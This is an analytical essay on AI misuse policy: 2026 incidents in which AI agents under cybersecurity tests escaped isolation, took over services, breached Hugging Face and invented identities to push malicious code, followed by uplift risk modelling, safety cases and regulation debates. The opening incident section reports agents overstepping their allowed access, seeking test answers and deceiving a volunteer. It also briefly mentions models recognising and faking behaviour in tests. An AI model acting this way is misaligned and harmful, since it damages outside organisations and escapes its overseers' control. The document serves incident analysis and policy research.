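In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, so it was not misuse as this field defines it. But the same questions apply as in misuse cases, and a criminal could use the same abilities.

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. The agents wanted the answers to the test and expected to find them at Hugging Face. OpenAI's account allows a fairly detailed timeline:

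- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- **5 July:** Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took it offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found.
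- **7 July:** The cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **8–9 July:** Agents set up another message board and reached the internet through a different flaw.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19–20 July:** After another alert, OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

Some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board.

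On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a third case, which began on 25 July. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

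### Were rules missing, or did people ignore them?

One explanation, which fits UK AISI's case well, is that nobody had set adequate requirements for containing models under test. AISI reports that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests. The legal news service Out-Law notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the team stopped everything within an hour. The published account does not identify any rule that the testers broke.

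The institute had guidelines on isolating tests, which recommended adapting the isolation to each test's design. But it had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The missing requirement may therefore be a duty to reassess a test's setup for each more capable model. The law probably did not fill this gap, because it only partly covers internal testing.

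The other explanation, that people did not follow ordinary security practice, fits OpenAI's case better. Many of its test environments shared one set of login details, which the agents used for their first message board without exploiting any flaw. On 19 July, agents took over a machine through a flaw that was already public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI writes that when the tests resumed in July, its incident response leaders did not know how significant the message board was.

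In OpenAI's defence, its agents also used previously unknown flaws, so installing updates promptly would not have stopped them. But good security practice allows for unknown flaws by using several independent barriers, and OpenAI now says that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

Stopping the run on 27 June probably would not have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI took the compromised service offline a week later, but it resumed the tests within two days and the agents found another way out. Before the tests resumed, somebody also needed to work out what the agents had been doing.

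It is unclear whether the staff broke a rule on 27 June. If OpenAI had a written procedure that called for a halt, this was an enforcement gap. If the decision was left to whoever was on call, a requirement was missing. The company's statement that a halt "was not required" fits either possibility. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) partly supports both explanations. This article from a security research firm presents the breach as a response failure in its title, but its experts also think the industry has yet to settle which standards and controls to adopt.

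Outside reviewers could not fully resolve the question. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The earlier warnings, in May and June, matter most for judging OpenAI's practice, and the main public account of them comes from OpenAI. That account is unflattering, which makes it somewhat more credible, but OpenAI still chose which evidence to include.

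Anthropic's misconfigured tests suggest poor practice, though they leave open whether any rule required somebody to check the configuration.

Poor practice seems to explain more of what happened at OpenAI, while missing requirements seem to explain more of what happened at UK AISI. In both cases, the testers deliberately removed protections from the models without putting strong enough ones around them. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But a test of a model's full abilities may have to run without those protections, so containment and monitoring have to be stronger.

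Both organisations are making changes of this kind. OpenAI is adding independent layers of network isolation and building tools to halt tests quickly. UK AISI will require testers to justify internet access, monitor tests as they run, and check that each task has a legitimate solution. These incidents alone are not enough to decide whether other testers should be required to do the same.

### What incident data cannot show

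One incident proves that a particular harm is possible, but it takes much more evidence to show how common the harm is, because the public only learns of an incident if somebody detects it, investigates it and decides to publish the findings.

Differences in detection rates alone can reverse the ranking of which misuse is most common. Suppose a company detects 60% of the fraud operations on its service but only 5% of the surveillance operations, and finds 30 fraud operations and five surveillance operations. Fraud looks six times as common, but surveillance is actually twice as common, with 100 operations (5/0.05) compared with 50 for fraud (30/0.60). In practice, nobody can make this correction with any confidence, because the detection rates are unknown.

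According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds concerning activity through its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The cases it finds therefore depend partly on who else is looking. It found an influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Its own tools may have missed both until then. Similar operations could easily exist in countries where nobody sent a tip.

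Publication narrows the sample further. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical misuse. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone who read only the five biological cases might conclude instead that most researchers at the institutions involved do alarming work.

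A larger sample helps only with some of these problems. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample gives a broader view of what banned users do, but it leaves out everyone who avoided detection. A rise in bans over the year could mean more attacks or better detection.

There is rarely a count of attempts either. If a company reports ten successful frauds, the safeguards might have failed in ten cases out of 12 or ten out of 100,000. UK AISI's incident is unusual because the institute knows how many runs it carried out. AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%).

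Even these percentages are hard to interpret. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so they are not 19 separate failures. The setup was also unusual, and the institute cannot yet say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

A lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, because an organisation may have missed some if it has never searched its records. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, but the public learned of them only at the end of July. UK AISI is now checking its past tests for behaviour it may have overlooked.

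### What mandatory reporting would add

Outsiders learn about many incidents only if a company chooses to publish them. Mandatory reporting would reveal incidents that companies would rather keep quiet, including those that make their safeguards look poor. If every developer used the same format, analysts could see whether a weakness affects one company or all of them. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already require reports of some serious incidents, but they don't always cover events that hurt nobody.

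Near misses, in which something goes wrong but causes no serious harm, are therefore also worth recording. They are probably more common than disasters, and they reveal many of the same weaknesses. UK AISI's incident was a near miss because the volunteer refused the malicious code. A record of it would show that the last effective barrier was one careful person, and that a less careful person might not stop an agent next time.

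Such records could also give other organisations more warning. OpenAI publicly disclosed its breach on 21 July, and the unsanctioned behaviour at UK AISI began four days later, which left little time to redesign a test. But in late May, OpenAI had already noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If it had been required to share that near miss promptly, other testers could have had about two months to reconsider their own setups.

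To be useful for finding gaps, a report should include:

- the model, its version and the setting, including which safeguards were on
- the first warning sign, the time it took somebody to act, and what finally stopped the activity
- the rules that applied and whether people followed them
- the number of comparable runs or requests, where the organisation knows it.

Reports about biological or cyber misuse would need a confidential version for regulators, because publishing a full description of what got past the safeguards could help the next attacker.

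Mandatory reporting would still depend on developers detecting incidents. A developer that monitors less will find fewer incidents and may look safer than a more careful competitor. Penalising every reported near miss would make this worse by giving developers a reason not to look. Regulators could instead penalise concealment and require each developer to state how much activity it reviewed and how. If one company reports two incidents after reviewing all its test runs and another reports two after reviewing 1% of its own, the second company probably has the larger problem.

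## Estimating the risk that remains

Red-teaming can show that a fraud gets past the safeguards, and an incident can show that somebody has tried it, but neither shows how much harm to expect. To estimate the expected yearly harm, the analyst has to estimate how many people will try the fraud each year, how often they will succeed and how much harm each success will do, then multiply the three. Subtracting the result of the same calculation for a world without the model gives the harm the model adds.

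### How the uplift model works

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a way to make this estimate from red-team results. They treat safeguards as a delay. A safeguard may not make misuse impossible, but it can make it take so long that most people give up. Their "uplift model" needs three kinds of information:

- How the chance of success grows with time. Experts estimate this for people with no AI model and for people with an unprotected model that answers everything.
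- How long people will keep trying before they give up.
- How much time the safeguards add, which the red team measures.

To measure the delay, experts write a set of requests that represent the route to harm, and each tester tries to get them answered. The developer records how long this takes and grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account but lets them keep it, and adds the time it would take to get a new one to the recorded time. A second team measures how long getting a new account takes by trying to get past the identity checks.

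Suppose a criminal needs 40 answers, and an unprotected model would provide them over 20 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 15 days, the criminal needs 35 days to reach the same chance of success. In symbols:

P_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*) = P_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests (40), *Q* is the number the criminal would make per day with an unprotected model (2), and *E* is the time spent evading the safeguards (15 days).

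Many people would stop before day 35. The model therefore averages the chance of success over everyone who tries:

yearly risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

In this formula, *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how people differ in the time they will spend. The integral is the average success rate.

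The developer does this calculation for three cases, which are no model, the model without safeguards, and the model with safeguards. Subtracting the risk with no model from the risk with the safeguarded model gives the marginal risk that remains. The result for the model without safeguards shows how high the risk could be if the safeguards failed, and comparing it with the result for the safeguarded model shows how much they reduce the risk.

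### The supplier fraud in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. An attempt is one fraudster's whole campaign against many firms, and there are 1,000 attempts a year. A fraudster who succeeds steals $50,000, which is about what six firms would lose at $8,000 each. Half the fraudsters give up after one week and half after five, for an average of three weeks.

With an unprotected assistant, each week of work adds 2 percentage points to the fraudsters' chance of success. Without an assistant, they progress a third as fast. With the safeguards on, they spend half their time rewording refused requests and opening new accounts, so they progress half as fast as with the unprotected assistant.

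| Situation | Success rate | Successes per year | Yearly losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2% | 20 | $1.0 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 6% | 60 | $3.0 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 3% | 30 | $1.5 million |

The safeguards cut the losses from $3.0 million to $1.5 million, and that $1.5 million is the residual risk. Fraudsters would have taken $1.0 million without the assistant, so the marginal risk is $0.5 million. (The fault tree gave a much higher success rate, 32%, because it left out people who give up and payments that banks stop.)

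The next step is to change one input at a time. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of sensitivity analysis as a way to identify the factors that most affect the residual risk.

| Change to one input | Losses with safeguards | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 2,000 attempts a year, with or without the assistant | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Banks recover half of every loss | $0.75 million | $0.25 million |
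| Success rate with safeguards is 4% | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Success rate without the assistant is 2.5% | $1.5 million | $0.25 million |
| The assistant attracts 200 extra fraudsters | $1.8 million | $0.8 million |

Doubling the number of attempts doubles the marginal risk, but so does raising the success rate with safeguards by a single percentage point. The marginal risk depends on the difference between two similar rates, so a small error in either can change it a lot. If the 2% and the 3% could each be wrong by half a point, the marginal risk could be anywhere between zero and $1.0 million. An analyst with limited time should therefore work on those two rates first.

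The last row departs from the model of Clymer and colleagues, which assumes that the number of attempts is the same with or without the AI model. That assumption is doubtful for fraud, because an assistant that can run 40 conversations at once makes the crime easier, and some people may try it who otherwise wouldn't have.

How the safeguards cause the delay also matters. Suppose each fraudster needs one week to find a jailbreak that then works on everything, rather than being slowed on every request. The impatient half give up without succeeding. The patient half have four weeks left and succeed 8% of the time, which makes 40 successes and $2.0 million in losses. If one of them posts the jailbreak online, nobody else needs that first week, and the losses return to $3.0 million. A red team should therefore record how long a method took to find and whether it keeps working once somebody has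 found it.

### From the estimate to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer argues that its assistant does not raise a certain kind of risk above a threshold. The argument needs three claims to be true:

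1. The assistant could push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. With the safeguards and the company's procedures in place, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

The uplift estimate supports only the second claim. If the man could also use the assistant to clone a supplier's voice for phone calls, even a careful estimate for fraudulent emails would leave out part of the risk, and the first claim would be false.

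The second claim also has to hold in the future, when people will have found new jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and correct any dangerous weakness within a month. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily and checked it with a simulation in which a jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold because each attempt at large-scale harm was slow.

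Fraud causes harm faster. If the safeguards were down for a month, losses would soon reach about $250,000 a month instead of $125,000, so the developer would need to respond within days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

Much of the argument depends on several other assumptions. One is that AI affects the risk only by saving people time, but an assistant could also help the man steal more from each firm. Another is that attempts are independent, which is false when fraudsters share jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. For example, a developer would hire testers who are more skilled than the novices they imitate. But a developer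 that is too cautious will keep raising false alarms and restrict honest users for no benefit.

Much of the evidence in their example is expert judgement, including the judgement that the test requests represent what criminals would ask and that the numbers are cautious enough. They give two arguments that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. The first, that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing, is less convincing now that models more often recognise tests. The second, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause large-scale harm, still seems reasonable.

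Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases more broadly. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence that it is safe. But AI developers tend to finish a model and then argue that it is safe because they could not find a problem. If nobody uses the argument to change the system, it becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", an exercise in approving decisions already made.

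This criticism applies in part to the example by Clymer and colleagues. The developer in their example keeps testing and repairing the safeguards after release, so the case is more than a document for approval. But it starts with a model that already has the dangerous ability, so it doesn't cover whether the developer could have prevented that, for instance by filtering the training data.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions two alternatives to arguing that safeguards are strong enough. A developer can show that the model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk, or it can make society more resilient to misuse. In the fraud example, recovering stolen money faster halves the marginal risk without any change to the assistant.

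### What would people use instead?

The 2% baseline assumes that fraudsters have no AI. That is unrealistic in late 2026, because a fraudster who could not use this assistant would probably try another. The most important alternatives are open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them after release.

Research groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the gap on an index combining many tests had averaged four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, according to the list of publications on its *Open-weight models* page.

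For cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and in simulated attacks on company networks. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and matched one from nearly seven months earlier in the longer attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the gap at six to seven months, using Epoch AI's cyber index and a later model, GLM-5.3. The two estimates use different tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that the gap has grown.

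A few months can still mean a large difference in ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, run by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The open model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of attack, which gives full control of a system. The American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks.

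But the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards that protect the public versions of the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks. To estimate marginal risk, the analyst needs to compare the open model with the protected closed models, and the gap between them is probably smaller than these scores suggest.

The baseline should also be a model that the person in the threat model can use. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (September 2026) describes a report by Mozilla, which advocates open models. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup that Mozilla lists needs at least 64 specialised chips. A lone fraudster won't have that hardware, but he could rent access from a hosting company, which might monitor him, or download a smaller and weaker model.

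UK AISI's results concern cyber tasks, and it warns against applying them to other abilities, so a baseline for fraud needs its own test. Its earlier fraud tests suggest that this baseline would be higher than one without AI, because "uncensored" open models gave noticeably more help than the other models.

#### Why a small marginal risk can hide a large total

Suppose fraudsters with an open-weight model succeed 2.8% of the time. The baseline rises to $1.4 million, so the protected assistant now adds only $0.1 million. Firms still lose $1.5 million a year. Even perfect safeguards on this assistant would save at most $0.1 million, because the fraudsters would switch to the open model.

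Marginal risk is therefore the right figure for judging a rule that applies to one model, while total risk shows whether society has a problem. Confusing the two can leave nobody responsible for the harm. If ten developers offer similar assistants, each can correctly report that removing its own would change almost nothing, even though AI as a whole adds $0.5 million to the losses. The remedy then has to apply to all ten developers or to somebody else, such as the banks.

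A developer could also hide growing risk by comparing each model only with its predecessor. If five releases in a row each raise the success rate by half a percentage point, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise the rate from 2% to 4.5% and yearly losses from $1.0 million to $2.25 million. It makes sense to report the risk against both a fixed baseline without AI and a baseline that includes the alternatives people can use today.

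Both baselines need dates because the risks change over time. When a closed model gains a new dangerous ability, open models may not have it yet, so the marginal risk is at its highest. The marginal risk falls as open models catch up, while the total risk may rise. For example, Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. AISI treats the time open models take to catch up as preparation time for defenders. A developer that releases the weights of a more capable model shortens that time for everyone.

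### Measuring uplift with people

The success rates in an uplift model can come from experts' guesses, but a randomised trial gives better evidence where one is possible. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI model and compare how many in each group succeed. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a large difference between the groups comes from differences in skill.

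Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a laboratory trial of this kind with 153 novices. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the full set of biological tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, so at first sight the models did not help.

The trial was too small to support that conclusion. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the models runs from a drop of 9 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 6. The result is therefore compatible with the models nearly doubling the success rate or lowering it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 10%, a trial would need roughly 1,000 people in each group, which would be very expensive in a laboratory.

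The models also date from mid-2025. On Epoch AI's index, the top score for an OpenAI model rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 159 in April 2026, and stronger models have followed. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The result is useful evidence against the claim that any chatbot from 2025 could turn most novices into capable virologists, but a poor basis for estimating how much a current model would help them.

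A trial also measures only some of the inputs to the uplift model. It can show how many people succeed in the time they have, but it doesn't show how many would attempt an attack or how long they would persist, and laboratory volunteers have different motives from criminals.

A trial of the supplier fraud would be much cheaper. A developer could randomly assign volunteers to work without AI, with the protected assistant or with an unprotected one, and have them try to deceive hired bookkeepers at fictional firms. This would replace the three invented success rates with measured ones. Adding a fourth group with access to an open-weight model would also let the developer measure the more realistic baseline.

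### Are the numbers falsely precise?

People often object that this kind of estimate multiplies guesses and presents the result as a measurement. Nobody knows how many people will attempt the supplier fraud next year. Once "$0.5 million" appears in a report, readers may repeat it without the assumptions behind it. The developer also has an interest in a low estimate and can get one by choosing a slightly higher baseline.

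Clymer and colleagues concede much of this. They call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and advise caution wherever a safety case depends heavily on its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer has to decide whether to release the assistant, and if it says only that the risk is "low", it is relying on similar guesses without showing them. When the guesses are written as numbers, a bank can object that the average loss is $80,000, or a fraud investigator that most fraudsters give up within two days, and the developer can see how each objection changes the estimate.

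This reply is convincing if the developer publishes the inputs and a range, but not if it publishes only the central figure, because outsiders would then have no inputs to challenge. For the fraud, the developer would report a marginal risk between zero and $1.0 million, depending mainly on the success rates with and without the assistant.

Estimates of this kind are also more useful for some harms than others. Fraud is common, so the developer can check the estimate against banks' records. If the estimate is 30 successful frauds a year and the records suggest 200, the estimate is badly wrong. A successful biological attack is so rare that decades could pass without a useful check. Estimating that risk can still help experts find out why they disagree, but a small difference between two such estimates is a poor reason to release one AI model and withhold another.

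### Who may accept what remains

The last step is to compare the estimate with the risk tolerance. Suppose the company allows its assistant to add at most $750,000 a year to losses from the supplier fraud. The central estimate of $500,000 is below the limit, but the top of the range is above it. Clymer and colleagues would use a cautious estimate, so the company would have to improve its safeguards or gather better evidence. The company should decide which figure to compare with the limit before it sees the result, because it will otherwise be tempted to choose one that allows the release.

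Whoever sets a tolerance also has to specify whether it covers marginal or total losses. The same assistant would fail a $750,000 limit on total losses even with perfect safeguards, because fraudsters take $1.0 million without any AI.

A tolerance for severe harm should limit the probability of a disaster as well as the expected loss. Thirty thefts of $50,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1.5 billion attack both have an expected loss of $1.5 million, but few people would consider them equally acceptable.

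Developers mostly judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum says its members make this decision after assessing their safeguards, and that they consider the wider risks and how they will deploy the model. Developers know the system best and can act quickly. But in the supplier fraud, the small firms lose the money while the developer earns the subscription fees, and nobody has asked the firms whether they accept the risk.

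Safety engineering has a clearer division of responsibility. Feakins and colleagues explain that a "risk owner", or duty holder, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. They also argue that regulators, users and developers all need a say in how much risk to tolerate. British safety regulation adds that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the risk owner may stop reducing it only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer whose estimate of $500,000 was under the limit would therefore still have to compare conversations across an account if it could do so cheaply.

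For AI models, it would be sensible for a legislature or regulator to set the limit after hearing from the people who bear the risk, and for a named executive at the developer to accept responsibility for staying within it. The executive's approval should cover a specific version of the model and expire on a set date, when the developer has to estimate the risk again. An expiry date has little effect for an open-weight model. Whoever approves its release also accepts the risk from every later modification, so the estimate should assume that users will remove the safeguards.

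## Deciding whether a new requirement is needed

If the remaining risk is above the tolerance, somebody has to reduce it, but a new requirement is only one way. The developer could strengthen a safeguard, a regulator could enforce an existing rule, or a bank could check more payments. A new requirement also creates burdens, including for honest users. Anyone who proposes one should therefore be able to show that it would do more good than the alternatives.

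### Six questions

1. Is there a credible path to harm?
2. Would an existing rule cover the risk if somebody enforced it?
3. How much of the risk is marginal?
4. Would the requirement act on the cause?
5. What would it cost, including lost legitimate use?
6. What result would show that it is unnecessary?

Suppose a legislator proposes a rule to stop the supplier fraud. Developers of AI assistants would have to compare the conversations on each account and block any account used to pose as several suppliers with the same bank details.

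A path to harm is credible if a real person could complete every step. It can be credible before anyone has lost money, because a red team can test the steps on invented firms. If every bookkeeper phoned the real supplier before paying, however, the path would not be credible, no matter how well the assistant wrote.

Criminal law is usually enforced too late to stop this fraud, but another existing rule might be enough. If a developer had promised to compare conversations and hadn't done it, a regulator could probably enforce that promise sooner than a legislature could pass a new law. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm a16z, recommends first funding the agencies that enforce existing law, then adding new law only where existing law falls short. That is sensible as long as enforcement comes early enough to prevent the harm.

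The marginal risk depends on who the rule applies to. If it applies to only one developer and fraudsters can switch to an open-weight model, the rule can save at most the $0.1 million a year estimated earlier.

A requirement can also address a real risk without addressing its cause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, companies and senators proposed audits, incident reports and a general duty of care. The blog AI Central objects that none of these covers how developers isolate their tests or fix flaws in their infrastructure, where the failure occurred. The objection is partly right. An auditor could inspect the isolation, and a duty of care might lead a developer to improve it, but a rule about isolating tests would address the problem more directly.

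A new requirement takes engineers' time and computing power, and it can harm honest users, such as a real supplier whose notices never reach its customers. The burden also falls unevenly, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more customers. AI Central argues that open-weight developers cannot host outside evaluators because they have no central organisation, but this is wrong for the many open-weight models that come from companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral.

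Finally, the legislator should say in advance what evidence would count against the proposal. For the fraud rule, this might be a trial in which people with the assistant deceive no more firms than people without it. If no result could count against a proposal, its supporters are relying on a value judgement. That can be legitimate, but they should say so, because more evidence would not change their minds.

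### What each kind of evidence proves

This table ranks evidence from weakest to strongest by how close it comes to showing that a requirement would prevent harm.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model can do something that the harm requires | Whether the safeguards would stop it, and whether anyone would try |
| Demonstrated safeguard failure | Testers with known skills and time got past the safeguards | Whether criminals would manage it, and how much the answers would help them |
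| Uplift trial | People did better at a task with the model than without it | Whether anyone would attempt the crime, and whether newer models help more |
| Observed misuse | Real people are trying, and some get help | Whether harm followed, and whether they needed the model |
| Observed harm | The whole path works, and somebody got hurt | How much the model contributed, and whether the rule would have prevented it |
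| Trial of the remedy | The measure reduces harm, at a known cost | Whether it keeps working once attackers adapt |

Stronger evidence doesn't always replace weaker evidence. A police file on a $50,000 email fraud is evidence of real harm, but it is a poor argument for a rule about AI if the fraudster could have written the emails without it. An uplift trial would be more useful for finding out whether AI made a difference, even though it involves no real losses.

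Trials of the remedy are the most useful and probably the rarest. They can be hard to run even for a common crime. The developer could switch on the comparison program for a random half of its accounts for three months. With 1,000 attempts a year, there would be about 125 in each half. If the program cut the success rate from 3% to 2.5%, the developer would expect about four successful frauds without the program and three with it, which is far too few to show whether the program worked. Staging the fraud with testers and counting how often a message reaches a third firm would work better, since the program should change that number much more.

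Evidence about biological attacks has to come from the upper rows of the table and from comparisons with other fields, because nobody should wait for observed harm and a trial on real attackers is impossible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also treats modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases as evidence for policy, alongside observed harm.

### The case for a high bar

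Two texts from 2024 argue that lawmakers should have strong evidence before they regulate. Both came out of the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argue that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They warn that a major law may do more harm than good if its drafters don't clearly understand the risk. They want researchers to study marginal risk by comparing AI models with existing tools such as search engines. They also complain that laws in America and Europe applied to models above a certain amount of training computation without solid evidence for the numbers chosen.

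Casado (2024), a partner at a16z, goes further in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, arguing that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with other computer systems, which are already subject to policies that governments have developed over decades. He points out that some interventions, such as building back doors into encryption, may even weaken security. He also gives examples of fears he considers unfounded. Many people thought OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since been in use for years with little effect on threats. Others expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 American presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example.

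The argument that unnecessary rules have drawbacks is strong, because a rule against a harm that never occurs still blocks honest requests and takes up the time of engineers who could be working on a harm that does. Casado's examples are weaker, because a few failed predictions don't show that other predictions will fail. He also wrote before Anthropic documented nine months of misuse in 2026 and before agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. His firm invests in AI companies, which would bear some of the cost of new rules, so his claims need checking, but this isn't a reason to dismiss them.

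A high bar works well for harm that is frequent and recoverable. Firms report stolen money and banks keep records, so a legislature that waits a year will know more about the supplier fraud. In the earlier estimate, the delay would cost firms at most a few hundred thousand dollars, and they could recover some of it through insurance or the courts.

Waiting for conclusive evidence before adding a requirement works badly for severe and irreversible harm, because the most convincing evidence would be the disaster itself. By the time researchers had finished a large enough laboratory trial, developers would probably have released several stronger models.

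### The case for gathering evidence first

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that a very high bar leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They give several reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
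- Some harms are hard to measure. It is fairly easy to notice a model insulting a group of people, and much harder to notice that it describes them in subtly worse terms.
- A good record can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth in 1986.
- The industry pays for much of the research. Tobacco companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a risk of the same in AI.

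They add that five of the 17 people who signed the article by Bommasani and colleagues had ties to companies that it did not list. A note later added to the article says that some affiliations were missing. The omission matters when deciding how far to trust the article, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a company can ask for more evidence in bad faith even when the evidence really is thin.

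Their proposal depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as which models they may release. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them document their tests. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing information.

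They list 15 goals that don't depend on which risk matters most. Among other things, governments would found AI institutes and protect whistleblowers, and developers would register their most capable models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. By their count, Britain had met only one goal in February 2025, by founding its institute. Several others, including incident reports and whistleblower protection, were still missing when the House of Commons committee listed its ten weaknesses in November 2026.

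One objection is that so much documentation would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it. This is convincing for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but less so for a company with 20 employees. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, and that evidence-based policy is meant to work that way. Developers may also produce documents nobody uses, a problem safety engineers would recognise. Casper and colleagues try to prevent this by having developers publish redacted versions and letting courts compare one developer's documents with another's.

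The two groups of researchers disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for highly committal policy, and they too want more transparency, reports of misuse and possibly a register of capable models. The sharper conflict is with Casado, whose principle would postpone a duty to report incidents until governments understood the marginal risk, because such a duty would depart from existing rules. Yet the reports would be one of the best ways to learn about that risk.

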